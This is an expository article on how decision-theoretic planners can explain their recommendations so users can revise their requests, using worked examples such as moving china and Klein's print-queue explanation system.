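# Explaining a decision-theoretic plan to its users so that they can revise what they asked for

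## What the planner computes and why its advice needs explaining

A decision-theoretic planner is a computer program that searches possible courses of action and recommends the one with the highest expected utility. To calculate a plan's expected utility, the program multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by a number for how much the user wants that outcome, then adds up the products. The approach combines two older fields, using planning research in artificial intelligence (AI) to find sequences of actions that reach a goal and decision theory to compare actions whose results are uncertain. Researchers have had medical treatment, robot control and disaster relief in mind, where plans can go wrong and failure has serious consequences.

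The user who receives a recommendation has usually supplied some of the information it is based on. Explaining the recommendation therefore helps them revise their request, because a user who can see why a plan was chosen can also see which of their own statements to change.

### Two kinds of numbers

The planner's model holds everything it calculates from: the actions on offer, the probabilities of their outcomes, and the user's objectives and utilities. In symbols, with P for probability and U for utility,

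EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes the plan might have.

Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, define a probability as a person's degree of belief given what they currently know. A probability in this sense always belongs to a particular person, such as the user or an expert. A utility is a number that reflects both how much the user wants an outcome and their attitude to risk. If complete success has a utility of 10 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, an outcome has a utility of 6 when the user would be equally happy with that outcome for certain or a gamble with a 60 percent chance of complete success and a 40 percent chance of nothing. A cautious person will give the same certain outcome a higher utility than a bold person will.

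Utilities can differ widely between users even when the world works the same way for all of them. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) gives this as a reason to study how a program should question its users. A removal firm could count its breakages once and use the figure for every customer, but it would have to ask each customer what half a load is worth. If somebody objects to a probability, evidence can settle the dispute, but the user has to settle a dispute about a utility.

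### Moving the china

*An Overview of Planning Under Uncertainty* (Blythe, 1999) gives the example of moving the kitchen china from an old apartment to a new one. Moving all of it unbroken has a utility of 10, moving half of it unbroken has a utility of 6, any outcome with broken china has a utility of −100, and everything else, including doing nothing, has a utility of 0. Unpacked china survives the drive with probability 0.7 and packed china with probability 0.95, but there is only enough packing material for half of the china.

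| Plan | Calculation | Expected utility | Expected utility if half a load is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive all of it unpacked | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 | −23 | −23 |
| Pack half and drive that | 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 | 0.7 | −5 |
| Leave it where it is | 1 × 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner recommends packing half. (Blythe rounds the 0.7 to 1.) This plan scores only slightly higher than the next best, on a scale from −100 to 10, and a user who heard only "pack half and drive" would not know how close the scores were.

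Suppose the user sees this plan and says that half a set of china is no use to them. The utility of a half load drops from 6 to 0, as in the last column. The packed trip now gains nothing when it succeeds and still loses 5 points in expected breakage, so the planner advises leaving the china where it is. The user's remark reversed the advice without any change to the car, the road or the boxes, because the packed trip beats staying put only if half a load is worth more than about 5.3.

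### Conditions, preferences and scores

A requirement is anything the user tells the planner about what they want, including the user's remark, and the specification is the full set of requirements as the planner receives them. The calculation above treated the remark as a soft preference, which the user will give up in exchange for something else. A planner could also have treated it as a hard constraint, which every acceptable plan must meet.

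Under that reading, all the china must reach the new apartment, so both the packed trip and staying put fail the condition. The planner has to recommend the unpacked trip, despite its value of −23 and a three in ten chance of breakage. If the user then adds that nothing may break, no acceptable plan remains, since even packed china breaks one time in twenty. The same few words can lead to the most cautious plan in the table, the most reckless one, or none, depending on how strictly the planner interprets them. People rarely say which conditions are strict. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models a request as a list of conditions in which a few are deal-breakers and most are open to trade, but the wording doesn't distinguish them.

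Where several objectives pull against each other, a common way to represent the trade is an additive value function. It scores an option on each objective separately, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results:

V(option) = w₁v₁(option) + w₂v₂(option) + … + wₙvₙ(option).

The weight is the share of the total score that one objective can contribute. *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (Klein, 1987) proposed an explanation system built around this kind of function and took its examples from a computer room. The space that holds jobs waiting to print is nearly full, and a huge file is waiting for a printer that is out of order. The operator can delete the file, which will anger its owner. The operator can also send it to a faster printer, which is available but takes only expensive paper, or copy it to tape for later, which means more work and a longer wait. If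 the operator does nothing, the queue fills up and the system crashes. Queue space, the operator's convenience, the cost of materials, the owner's satisfaction and speed all count, and no option is best on all of them.

Klein assumed that the outcome of each of these actions is certain, reasoning that a printer unreliable enough to require probabilities should be replaced. An additive value function like this ranks sure outcomes but does not represent the user's attitude to risk. Adding values can also give the wrong result when objectives depend on each other. The goal of the move is to have the china at the new apartment and unbroken, and Blythe warns that a plan that delivers it broken should not get half the credit.

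### Choices that follow one another

Many plans cannot be a fixed list of steps, because the right next step depends on what has happened so far. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for this. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each state that an action may lead to, and a reward for taking an action in a state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and it is the form a plan takes in an MDP. The best policy satisfies

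V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

In words, the value of state s is the reward R for the best available action a, plus the average value of the states s′ that may come next. The factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In one version of the china example, the mover loads the car, listens to the weather report, and drives over the mountain if the report is good or around it if the report is bad. The policy covers both cases, although only one will happen, and a realistic policy covers many more.

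### What a bare recommendation leaves out

Anyone can check the table above by hand, but that quickly stops being possible because the number of endings can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. If the packing itself fails half the time, the three-step plan of packing, loading and driving already has four possible endings, with probabilities 0.475, 0.025, 0.35 and 0.15. The china survives in two of them, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.825.

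Planners take shortcuts to limit computation, and these remove some of the information a user might ask to see. DRIPS, a planner from the 1990s, compares whole families of unfinished plans by the best and worst they could achieve. With a choice of two routes, the packed plans in Blythe's example fall between −17.6 and 0.7 and the unpacked ones between −37 and −23. The worst packed plan beats the best unpacked one, so DRIPS drops the unpacked family without completing any of its plans. A user who asks what was wrong with driving unpacked over the mountain is therefore asking about a plan the program never evaluated.

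Printing the totals does not help much either. According to Henrion and colleagues, an analyst who shows a decision maker the expected utility of each option and tells them to take the highest is unlikely to persuade them. Practising analysts learned early that clients cared more about understanding why one option beat another, and which assumptions the answer depended on, than about the numbers or even the recommendation. This is professional experience, not an experimental result, but it comes from people whose living depended on clients accepting their advice.

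A user who could follow all the arithmetic would still have reason to question its inputs. Blythe describes the reliance on complete, detailed models as a "blind spot" of the whole field, since writing down full probabilities for every action is tedious at best and usually impossible. A later version of his own example, in which the landlord has to be waiting at the new apartment with the key, shows how much an omission can matter. In each period of the drive there is a 5 percent chance that the landlord gives up and leaves, so the probability that he is still there when the car arrives is 0.86. With the original utilities, where an undelivered load is worth 0, the packed trip is then worth 0.95 × 0.86 × 6 − 5, or about −0.1, and the planner should advise staying at home. Phoning the landlord before setting off cuts his chance of leaving to 2 percent per period and raises the trip's value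 to nearly 0.4. The user may well know about the landlord when the planner does not, but will think to mention him only if the explanation makes clear that the plan assumes the apartment will be open.

Users are also unsure of the part of the model that they supply, their goals and preferences. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, describes the meetings that NASA held every Martian night during the first year of its Mars Exploration Rover mission. Geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers had to agree on the next day's activities, and together they wanted more than the rover's time, energy and data storage allowed. They could not simply give a planner their goals, because at the start of a meeting the scientists did not know what was achievable, what their goals should be or how much one goal was worth against another. They worked that out by proposing options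 and looking at them. Smith thought that questioning them directly would be slow and annoy them, because they did not know some of their own preferences. His evidence comes from one unusual group of users, but a recent experiment with travel-planning agents supports his view. In it, Zhang and colleagues compared showing plans to a simulated user with asking about preferences.

Finally, the advice needs explaining because somebody has to answer for the decision. European law already includes a similar requirement. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed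 the result might be enough, but handing over the algorithm would not, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible enough. The first kind of explanation is close to telling the mover that a different value for half a load would have changed the plan.

The case concerned personal data, and the customer had not set the goals of the system that judged her, so the ruling does not apply to a person who plans their own move. It is more relevant to a manager or an official who adopts a planner's advice on behalf of others. *Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases certain decisions about them on a high-risk AI system's output. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that an amendment has postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access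 to essential services, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### From a plan to a better one

About thirty researchers discussed these problems in March 1998 at a Stanford symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Decision analysis had developed for high-stakes choices, such as large investments, military strategy and medical treatment, which justified weeks of interviews to build a model. The participants wanted to know whether it could also help with everyday decisions, where the effort of obtaining a full set of probabilities and utilities might well outweigh the benefit of a better choice.

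Their answer was to stop trying to complete the model in advance. An automated travel agent can book a trip without knowing all of a customer's tastes, and it usually cannot tell beforehand which ones will matter. So it should interleave elicitation (finding out the user's preferences) with the search for a plan. It can leave unimportant parts of the model coarse, or omit them, and ask for detail where that might change the result. The symposium also stressed that such systems must be self-explanatory, because a user who adds preferences a few at a time needs to see how each one affected the solution. The papers in AAAI's *Interactive and Mixed-Initiative Decision-Theoretic Systems* cover both explanation and elicitation, from explaining the predictions of probabilistic models to refining a driver's route preferences interactively. The case for self-explanation was an argument about design,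 and experiments are needed to find out whether it helps users.

Together, these ideas form a loop. The planner proposes a plan and explains it, the user objects, a person or program changes the model to reflect the objection, and the planner computes a new plan. Klein described an early form of this loop in 1987. He wrote that users should not accept a program's choices blindly, and that when the justification fails to convince them, they will want to modify the model until it does. This stopping rule is weak because a user can keep editing the model until the program's choices match what they already thought.

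Later work focused less on repairing a model and more on helping people decide what they want. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) replaces the traditional sequence of selecting goals, computing a plan and executing it with a process in which users explore possible plans until they are satisfied. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues define each step as the goals the user cares about, the subset of those goals that the next plan must meet, and a sample plan that meets them, if one exists. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but dinner and the match both fall in the evening. The current plan includes the match. When the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system answers that the match would have to be dropped, and the parent then decides which goals to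 enforce in the next step. The exchange involves no probabilities or utilities. The explanation shows which goal must be dropped to meet another, and the parent, who may never have compared dinner with the match before, decides whether to drop it.

The china example can go through another round of explanation and revision. After the user's first objection, the planner recommends staying put, and the explanation is that a 5 percent chance of breakage costs 5 points while moving half a load earns nothing to offset that. The user replies that they could simply drive twice. This objection concerns the list of actions, so the revision adds a plan with two packed trips. If the trips are independent, everything arrives unbroken with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the expected utility is 0.9025 × 10 − 0.0975 × 100, or about −0.7. Staying put is still better, by less than a point. The user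 might now question the −100, which they have not yet had to justify, and wonder whether one broken plate is really ten times as bad as a successful move is good.

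## Justifying a choice that trades off several objectives

Before designing a program that could justify its choices, Klein studied how people justify theirs. He interviewed twelve computer operators at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center and gave each the same version of the print-queue problem. They could copy the waiting file to tape, print it on another machine, call its owner, wait for the broken printer to be repaired, or install a new printer just for this job. Each operator ranked the five options, then explained why the top one was best and why one option in a given pair was better than the other.

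The operators talked mainly about their goals, both general ("That's what we're here for, to service the users") and narrower, such as saving an operator work. They explained how much a goal mattered in general and the conditions under which their answer held. For example, one said that if the system was going down, "you go with the quickest".

The operators Klein interviewed left a lot out of their explanations. When he asked why waiting for the repair was better than installing a new printer, one operator just laughed and said "cost!" The same operator preferred tape to waiting because tape was quick. Cost and speed both influenced these choices, but each time the operator named only the one that distinguished the two options. The operators also gave few figures, mostly when they went through the steps of a plan. Otherwise they used phrases like "an enormous expense". The designer of an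 earlier explanation program had assumed that an explanation should include every reason for a decision, and Klein wrote that his interviews refuted this.

Operators often defended one option by pointing to the weaknesses of the others. One operator who wanted to call the file's owner described how long it would take to fetch a tape or get a printout. Another doubted that the owner could use the second printer's output.

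Klein's study is weak evidence for how people justify choices in general, because it covered only twelve people at one site discussing one invented problem. Klein gave examples rather than counts, and he recorded what the operators said without testing whether it would have convinced anyone. He also found that operators did not all rank the same set of actions the same way, so an explanation has to make clear whose priorities it rests on.

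### Scoring the print-queue options

In Klein's worked example, the operator can deal with the file in eight ways: move it to its owner's private disk space ("dasd", IBM's term for disk storage), print it on a fast printer with expensive paper, print it on a slow printer with cheap paper, copy it to tape, delete it, deliver it on punched cards, deliver it on microfiche, or install a duplicate printer.

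Four objectives decide between them. The owner's satisfaction has a weight of 0.5, material cost and the time taken to clear the queue have 0.2 each, and the operator's time has 0.1. Satisfaction divides equally into turnaround time and the form of the output, which gives five weights of 0.1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2. Each of the five has its own scale from 0 to 1. On turnaround, an extra wait of five minutes or less scores 1, a wait of 20 to 40 minutes scores 0.4, and a wait of more than an hour scores 0. Moving the file to disk delays its owner by 32.1 minutes, so turnaround contributes 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 to that plan's total. These are the contributions for the four best plans:

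| Plan | Operator time | Turnaround | Form | Cost | Clearing time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to disk (dasd) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Expensive printing | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Cheap printing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Copy to tape | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Deleting the file scores 0.5, higher than the other three plans. Klein set the scales by intuition, without the formal questioning that a real analysis would need, so the numbers only illustrate the method.

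### WHY and WHY NOT

The program that Klein proposed, UTIL, would recommend moving the file to disk. A user who then typed WHY would get a comparison with the two closest rivals, which the program would work out for each rival in four steps:

1. Check whether the winner is at least as good as the rival on every objective and better on at least one. If so, it dominates the rival, and the explanation can stop there.
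2. Otherwise, subtract the rival's contribution from the winner's on each objective.
3. Drop every objective on which the difference is zero or negative.
4. Take the remaining objectives in order of size, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total of the negative differences.

Compared with expensive printing, disk differs by 0, −0.15, 0, +0.12 and +0.08. Its largest advantage is cost, but 0.12 does not outweigh the loss of 0.15 on turnaround. Adding clearing time brings the total advantage to 0.20, which does, so the explanation has to include both. Compared with cheap printing, disk differs by 0, −0.10, +0.05, 0 and +0.12, and the advantage in clearing time outweighs the loss on turnaround by itself. Comparing disk with copying to tape would need no arithmetic, because disk is better on four of the five measures and equal on the fifth.

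The resulting text follows the interviews closely. It begins with the circumstances ("Assuming that queue space is a little low"), names only the objectives that remain after the four steps, and describes the competing plan's weakness using a phrase stored with the plan, such as the $100 worth of paper that expensive printing uses. The program can also add that most shift managers would choose the same plan, which it determines by running the value functions it stores for them.

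This answer leaves out the fact that expensive printing gets the file to its owner half an hour sooner. Turnaround is the largest single difference between the two plans, but WHY omits it because Klein interpreted the command as a request for the case in favour. The trade-off appears only when the user asks about a particular rival with WHY NOT, which includes the most important losses as well as the gains. For punched cards the differences are 0, −0.05, +0.225, +0.04 and +0.16, and the user is told first that cards are slightly better on turnaround, then that disk is much better on the form of the output. If the user asked about expensive printing, the reply would have to include its faster turnaround and then set cost and clearing time against it.

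The words "slightly" and "much" come from the unweighted scores, which differ by 0.2 on turnaround and by 0.9 on form. They describe how far apart two plans are on an objective, not how much that objective affects the choice. A plan could still be called "much better" on an objective with a weight of 0.01. Users can get the weights with a further command, DETAIL. This command moves down the tree of objectives, while RELEVANCE moves up it.

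Klein worked out these exchanges by hand for a thesis proposal. He wrote that he would not be ready to advocate the methods until he had built them and tried them on several examples.

### From a proposal to a framework

*A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice* (Klein and Shortliffe, 1995) presented the approach as a general method for explaining and refining additive value functions, with demonstrations in marketing, process control and medicine. *User Explanation*, a review from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, describes the method's two main concepts. The compellingness of an objective is the weighted difference between two options on that objective (step 2 above). An objective is notably compelling if its compellingness is more than k standard deviations above the average, where the program can adjust k for each user. In a typical output comparing two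 software packages, price "provides the most compelling reason for the choice". Another output lists the reasons for each package side by side.

Changing k makes explanations shorter or longer, but the selected reasons may not be enough to justify the choice. The sizes of the five differences between disk and expensive printing average 0.07, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so with k at 1 an objective needs a difference of about 0.13 to qualify. Only turnaround does, and the winner loses on turnaround. With k at 0, cost and clearing time qualify too. The 1987 rule has no setting to adjust and always selects enough advantages to offset the losses, so it is safer when the user wants to know why the winner won.

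### Other ways to make the argument short

In 2006, Carenini and Moore adopted the measure of compellingness for a program that writes arguments for or against an option. According to *User Explanation*, their experiment confirmed that conciseness affects how well an argument works, but only marginally supported the idea that arguments should be tailored to the user's preferences.

Labreuche's 2011 method instead searches for a change in the weights that would reverse the choice, then builds the explanation around the objectives whose weights had to change. In the print queue, expensive and cheap printing would tie at 0.80 if all five objectives counted equally. With Klein's weights, expensive printing leads by 0.02 because it is better on turnaround and form, which weigh 0.25 each, and worse on cost, which weighs 0.2. A list of differences in contribution would not show that the weights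 alone break the tie. The review from Rio found no consensus on whether a threshold or an analysis of the weights better identifies the decisive objectives.

A third method produces an argument that a user can check one step at a time. In *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015), each step uses one advantage to cancel one smaller disadvantage, until no disadvantages remain. With n objectives, an explanation needs at most n/2 + 2 steps, with n/2 rounded down, so five objectives need at most four. In the print queue, this works for disk against cheap printing, where the gain of 0.12 in clearing time cancels the loss of 0.10 in turnaround. It fails for disk against expensive printing because no single advantage is as large as the 0.15 lost on turnaround. The user has to accept that two smaller gains together outweigh one larger loss. The method does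 include an efficient algorithm that either finds an explanation or shows that none exists.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, choose reasons in much the same way. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes explanations that split a reward into parts and report only the critical points for and against an action.

*Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) simplifies the model itself, whereas the methods above shorten only the explanation. It infers an additive value function from examples of a person's decisions and selects the criteria at the same time, accepting a slightly worse fit to the examples in return for a simpler function. A function with three objectives is easier to explain in full than one with ten, so the explanation can cover everything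 the program used in its calculation. However, the simpler function may recommend a different option. Removing the operator's time, the least important objective, from Klein's function moves copying to tape from fourth place to second, because the ten minutes of handling no longer count against it. A program that learns from past decisions would keep that objective only if it mattered in some of them.

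### Small reasons that add up

Most of the objectives in a large model have tiny weights. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) mentions a study for the US Air Force that rated 43 concepts for future systems on 134 attributes, which puts the average weight below 0.01. Suppose that in such a model the winner gains 0.12 on one objective and 0.03 on each of ten others, and loses 0.10 elsewhere. WHY names only the first objective, although the ten small gains add up to 0.30. A user who replies that the first objective doesn't matter to them will expect different advice but get the same advice. The punched cards are a small example. WHY NOT gives their form as the reason for rejecting them, but disk would still win by 0.15 if the user had no objection to cards and form dropped out of the model.

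The rule does include small reasons when the argument needs them. Expensive printing beats cheap printing by 0.05 on turnaround, 0.05 on form and 0.04 on clearing time, and loses by 0.12 on cost. No two of these gains outweigh the loss, so WHY would name all three. The argument does not need the objectives that WHY omits, and a user can still see them with DETAIL. This is a fair defence of the rule for a user who only wants to know whether the choice is sound, but a weaker one for a user who intends to change the model, because the explanation does not show which objectives would have to change before the advice did.

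The size of a reason also depends on how finely the model divides it. If the cost advantage of 0.12 over expensive printing were split into paper, ink and wear at 0.04 each, WHY would list clearing time first, then two of the three cost items, and omit the third, even though the plans had not changed. Comparing whole branches of the tree would avoid this, as long as the user would recognise the branches.

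It is unclear how much people value brevity in explanations. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites psychological research in which people often preferred explanations that mention more causes. It argues that a better explanation need not be minimal, though it grants that shorter ones often seem better. That research is about why events happen, so it may not apply to the reasons for a choice. The paper measures redundancy by comparing a message's value to the listener with the effort of producing it. By that measure, an operator with a minute to act may need only one reason, while a manager reviewing the weights may need all of them.

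Some reasons that people give cannot be expressed in a weighted sum. *User Explanation* criticises the whole family of methods for ignoring cut-off values. An operator who may not spend more than $50 will reject expensive printing whatever its other merits, so explaining its 0.08 for cost would not help them. The explanation should present that limit as a hard constraint.

### Objectives that depend on each other

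The four steps of WHY make sense only if the contributions can be added. Smith and Dyer distinguish two conditions for this. Under mutual preferential independence, the trade-off between any two objectives stays the same whatever the levels of the others. With three or more objectives, this is necessary and sufficient for an additive value function to exist. Difference independence is stronger and requires that an improvement on one objective be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. An analyst who scores each objective separately, without asking about trade-offs, relies on both conditions. According to Smith and Dyer, most practitioners score objectives this way. Klein acknowledged in a footnote that comparing scores across objectives requires a measurable value function, one whose differences reflect strength of preference.

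Smith and Dyer give a health example in which the first condition holds and the second fails. A person values a life at q × √l × u, where q is health quality from 0.2 to 1, l is the number of years up to 50, and u depends on what they can afford to consume. Better health is worth more to this person if they have longer to enjoy it. An analyst who asks about each part separately will get sensible answers and then wrongly add them. With consumption held constant and equal weights on health and length of life, the sum is 0.57 for one year in perfect health and 0.49 for forty-nine years in the poorest health considered. The person's own values are 1 and 1.4, so the sum reverses their preference.

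The print queue may have a similar fault, even though Klein's conversations with operators suggested that the independence conditions held. Good paper has no value if the printout never arrives, so the value of form must depend on turnaround. Deleting the file gets the top score for operator time, cost and clearing time, and its total of 0.5 ranks it above punched cards, which score 0.475 but deliver the data within 15 minutes. Operators might accept that ranking when a crash is close, but it would be hard to justify to the file's owner.

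Defenders of the additive form reply that it works well enough. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026) reports that weighted sums remain among the most widely used methods because they are intuitive and easy to compute. It also cites simulations by Stewart from 1995 in which rankings stayed stable when an additive function approximated a more complex one. Another reply, which Klein took from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, is that needing complicated functions is often a sign of badly chosen objectives. Replacing form and turnaround with a single objective, such as how useful the output is when it arrives, might remove the dependence between them. Klein also kept separate value functions for different circumstances, since operators would give up more of their time to please a file's owner when 25 percent of the queue was free than when only 5 percent was.

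The simulations support using additive functions to rank options, but an explanation needs more than a ranking. In the health example, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the new function ranks every life correctly. But it puts the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1 at about 0.45, while the person considers 0.6 halfway. A program that used this function would give the right advice but misreport how much each improvement meant to the person.

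Smith and Dyer recommend two checks that a program could make before it explains anything. The first is whether the trade-off between two objectives would change if a third were better or worse. The second is whether the value of improving one objective depends on the levels of the others. If the trade-offs stay the same but the value of an improvement varies, a multiplicative function may fit, but the program can then no longer use the simple subtraction that WHY depends on.

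### Scores for certain outcomes

Klein conceded that his assumption that outcomes are certain was less suitable for planning medical treatment, where uncertainty is central to the choice. The assumption can also cause problems in the computer room if just one device is unreliable. Suppose that the transfer to disk works nine times in ten and otherwise destroys the file, an outcome worth 0.5, the same as deletion. The average value is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.815, slightly above the 0.80 for expensive printing, so a program that averaged the scores would still recommend disk for the same two reasons as before.

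The average is valid only if the operator is neutral about gambles on this scale. A neutral operator would choose disk whenever the transfer worked more than about 86 percent of the time. A cautious operator might require 95 percent and otherwise pay for the expensive paper. The two could agree with every weight and score in the table and still choose different plans, so more detail about cost or clearing time would not explain their disagreement. To advise either of them, the program would have to ask which gambles they would accept and replace the values with utilities.

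## Justifying a plan whose steps have uncertain outcomes

The reasons for a plan are harder to state when it has several steps with uncertain outcomes. An action may be worth taking only because of its effect much later, and even then the benefit holds only on average. For example, phoning the landlord before the drive moves no china and has no value by itself. It helps only at the end of the trip, by raising the probability that somebody is there to open the door from 0.86 to 0.94. On about 92 trips in 100, the call makes no difference, because the landlord would have waited anyway or leaves despite it.

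A user who asks why they should phone needs to know about that later event and how much more likely the call makes it. When the plan involves only one landlord, a sentence is enough to explain this. A policy for choosing university courses can lead through millions of states, so a program has to select the few facts that the justification depends on.

### From a decision tree to a sentence

A decision tree draws each action as a branch that splits at every uncertain event, with a probability on each split and a utility at each end. Human analysts can explain such trees intuitively, but early programs could do so only with mathematical arguments, which put physicians off. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, describe a program that avoids the mathematics in three steps:

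1. Compare the branches for two actions and find what makes their expected utilities differ, which may be the shape of the tree or an inequality between matching numbers.
2. Choose an explanation technique and apply it to the most significant of these variables, which produces a symbolic expression that justifies the choice.
3. Turn the expression into English, without formulas, probabilities or utilities.

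The trees for driving with and without a phone call have the same shape and differ only in the landlord's chance of leaving. The explanation would be that the user should phone because the landlord is then more likely to wait. Packing half the china differs from driving all of it unpacked in two ways, since packed china is less likely to break but less of it arrives. A sentence can state both differences, but without numbers it can't show how much one outweighs the other.

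Langlotz and colleagues suggest that clinicians may find these explanations more persuasive than those from decision analysis or symbolic reasoning alone. That is plausible for a physician checking that the advice makes sense. The mover who is thinking about changing a utility also needs to know how much half a load must be worth before the packed trip is better than staying put, and a purely verbal explanation would leave that out.

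### Explaining by likely stories

People who reason aloud about uncertain events often tell stories. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (1990) gave volunteers several such problems. In one, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and may have either a cold or an allergy to a cat. The volunteers hardly used numbers. Most often they built one or more complete scenarios and judged which was more likely.

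Their program, QIQ, explains a probability in the same way. Before Harry sneezes, the probability that he has a cold is 0.08 and the probability that the house has a cat is 0.1. After he sneezes, two scenarios account for nearly all the probability: he has a cold and there is no cat (0.47), or he has no cold and a cat has set off an allergy (0.48). QIQ explains that these are about equally likely because colds are rare, although cats are rare too, and concludes that a cold is slightly more likely than not, at 0.52. It puts causes before effects and marks surprises with "but", as in "cat, but no allergy".

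QIQ keeps its explanations short by grouping the least probable scenarios together, as long as they make up less than 15 percent of the probability in a list. This works for a diagnosis but can mislead in a decision. The packed trip without a phone call has three possible endings:

| Ending | Probability | Utility | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the china arrives intact | 0.81 | 6 | 4.9 |
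| The china is intact but the door is locked | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| The china breaks | 0.05 | −100 | −5.0 |

A 15 percent cut-off would keep the first two endings and put the breakage under "other", although the breakage is the main reason to stay at home. Henrion and Druzdzel saw this problem and proposed weighing scenarios by expected utility when the user has a decision to make. They noted that in medicine, an unlikely scenario that ends in death may deserve a mention more than a likelier one with minor consequences.

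Weighing by utility doesn't fully solve the problem either. The locked door contributes 0, so the program would leave it out, but the trip would be worth 0.8 more if the landlord always waited, and the user could call and ask the landlord to wait. To find the locked-door scenario, a program would have to compare each ending with what the user could have had instead.

### The fewest terms that prove the choice

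Long plans have too many scenarios to list. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, count visits to states instead. The occupancy frequency of a state, written λ, is the expected number of times a policy visits it from a given starting state, with later visits counting for less if the model discounts the future. For a policy π that starts in state s₀,

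λ(s′) = δ(s′, s₀) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) λ(s),

where the sum runs over all states s, and δ is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. Suppose a file waits for a broken printer, and the repair succeeds with probability 0.5 in each period. The file then spends an expected two periods waiting, including the first. If γ is 0.9, the equation becomes λ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × λ, which gives a discounted frequency of about 1.8.

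A policy's value is each state's frequency times its reward, added up over all states:

V = Σ λ(s) × R(s, π(s)).

This sum equals the value that the recursive MDP equation gives for the starting state, but writing it as a sum lets a program pick out the terms that matter. States with the same reward can share a term. Khan and colleagues built a course-advising model with 117.4 million states, but its rewards depended on only two degree requirements with two possible values each, so the sum had four terms.

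An explanation is sufficient if the terms it shows prove that the recommended action is the best one, and minimal if no smaller set would do. To test a set of terms, the program assumes the worst about everything it leaves out:

V(explanation) = Σ λ × r over the terms shown + Σ λ × r_min over the terms omitted,

where r is the reward that goes with a term and r_min is the lowest reward it could have had. The result must exceed the value of every other action, where that value assumes that the planner takes the other action now and follows the best policy afterwards. The program ranks the terms by how much each would add, which is λ × (r − r_min), and takes them from the top until the test succeeds.

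Suppose the best action's value is the sum of the terms 6.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the lowest possible reward is 0, and the second-best action's value is 7.9.

| Terms shown | Value with omitted terms at 0 | More than 7.9? |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 6.0 | No |
| 6.0 and 2.5 | 8.5 | Yes |
| 6.0, 2.5 and 1.0 | 9.5 | Yes |

Two terms are enough, so the explanation can omit the third. All three would be necessary if a rival were worth 8.7 or if the worst case were lower. For example, if the last term came from a frequency of 0.5 and a reward of 2, and that reward could have been as low as −2, omitting the term would subtract a further point, reducing 8.5 to 7.5.

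The program then puts each term into one of three templates. If the recommended action reaches a set of states at least twice as often as any other action, the program describes the frequency as "higher than any other action". If it has the highest frequency by a smaller margin, the wording is "as high as any other action", and otherwise the program gives only the frequency. (For outcomes to be avoided, "lower" and "low" replace "higher" and "high".) A student might read that taking two particular courses is likely to lead to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The wording would be the same whether the next best action had a frequency of 0.86 or 0.5.

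On the original china problem, the method needs only one term to justify packing half, namely that half the china arrives intact 0.95 times. Breakage already has the lowest reward, so assuming the worst about it changes nothing, and the test succeeds with 5.7 − 5 = 0.7 against 0 for staying put. A term with the lowest reward never adds anything, so it never has to appear. Khan and colleagues argue that information about dead ends is implicit in the terms shown, and a careful reader can work out the 5 percent from the 95. But a mover deciding whether to accept the risk would probably want to see the 5 percent stated. The templates also give frequencies without rewards, so they omit the 6 and the −100, which the user supplied and could change.

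### How short the explanations were, and what students thought

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two models. One is a course adviser that recommends pairs of electives to students who must pass six electives in three academic terms. Its probabilities come from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. An explanation with one term was enough in 134 of the 182 states tested, and two terms were enough in the other 48. No explanation could have required more than two, because each of the two reward variables has a lowest value that never needs a term.

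Their other model, which prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands, is a better test because its rewards produce 19 terms. Across 382 randomly generated states, the explanations needed two to six of these terms. They tended to be longer when the second-best action was closer in value to the best. On average, the second-best action was worth 51 percent as much as the best when the explanation had two terms, and 69 percent when it had six. A long explanation is therefore a rough sign that the choice was close.

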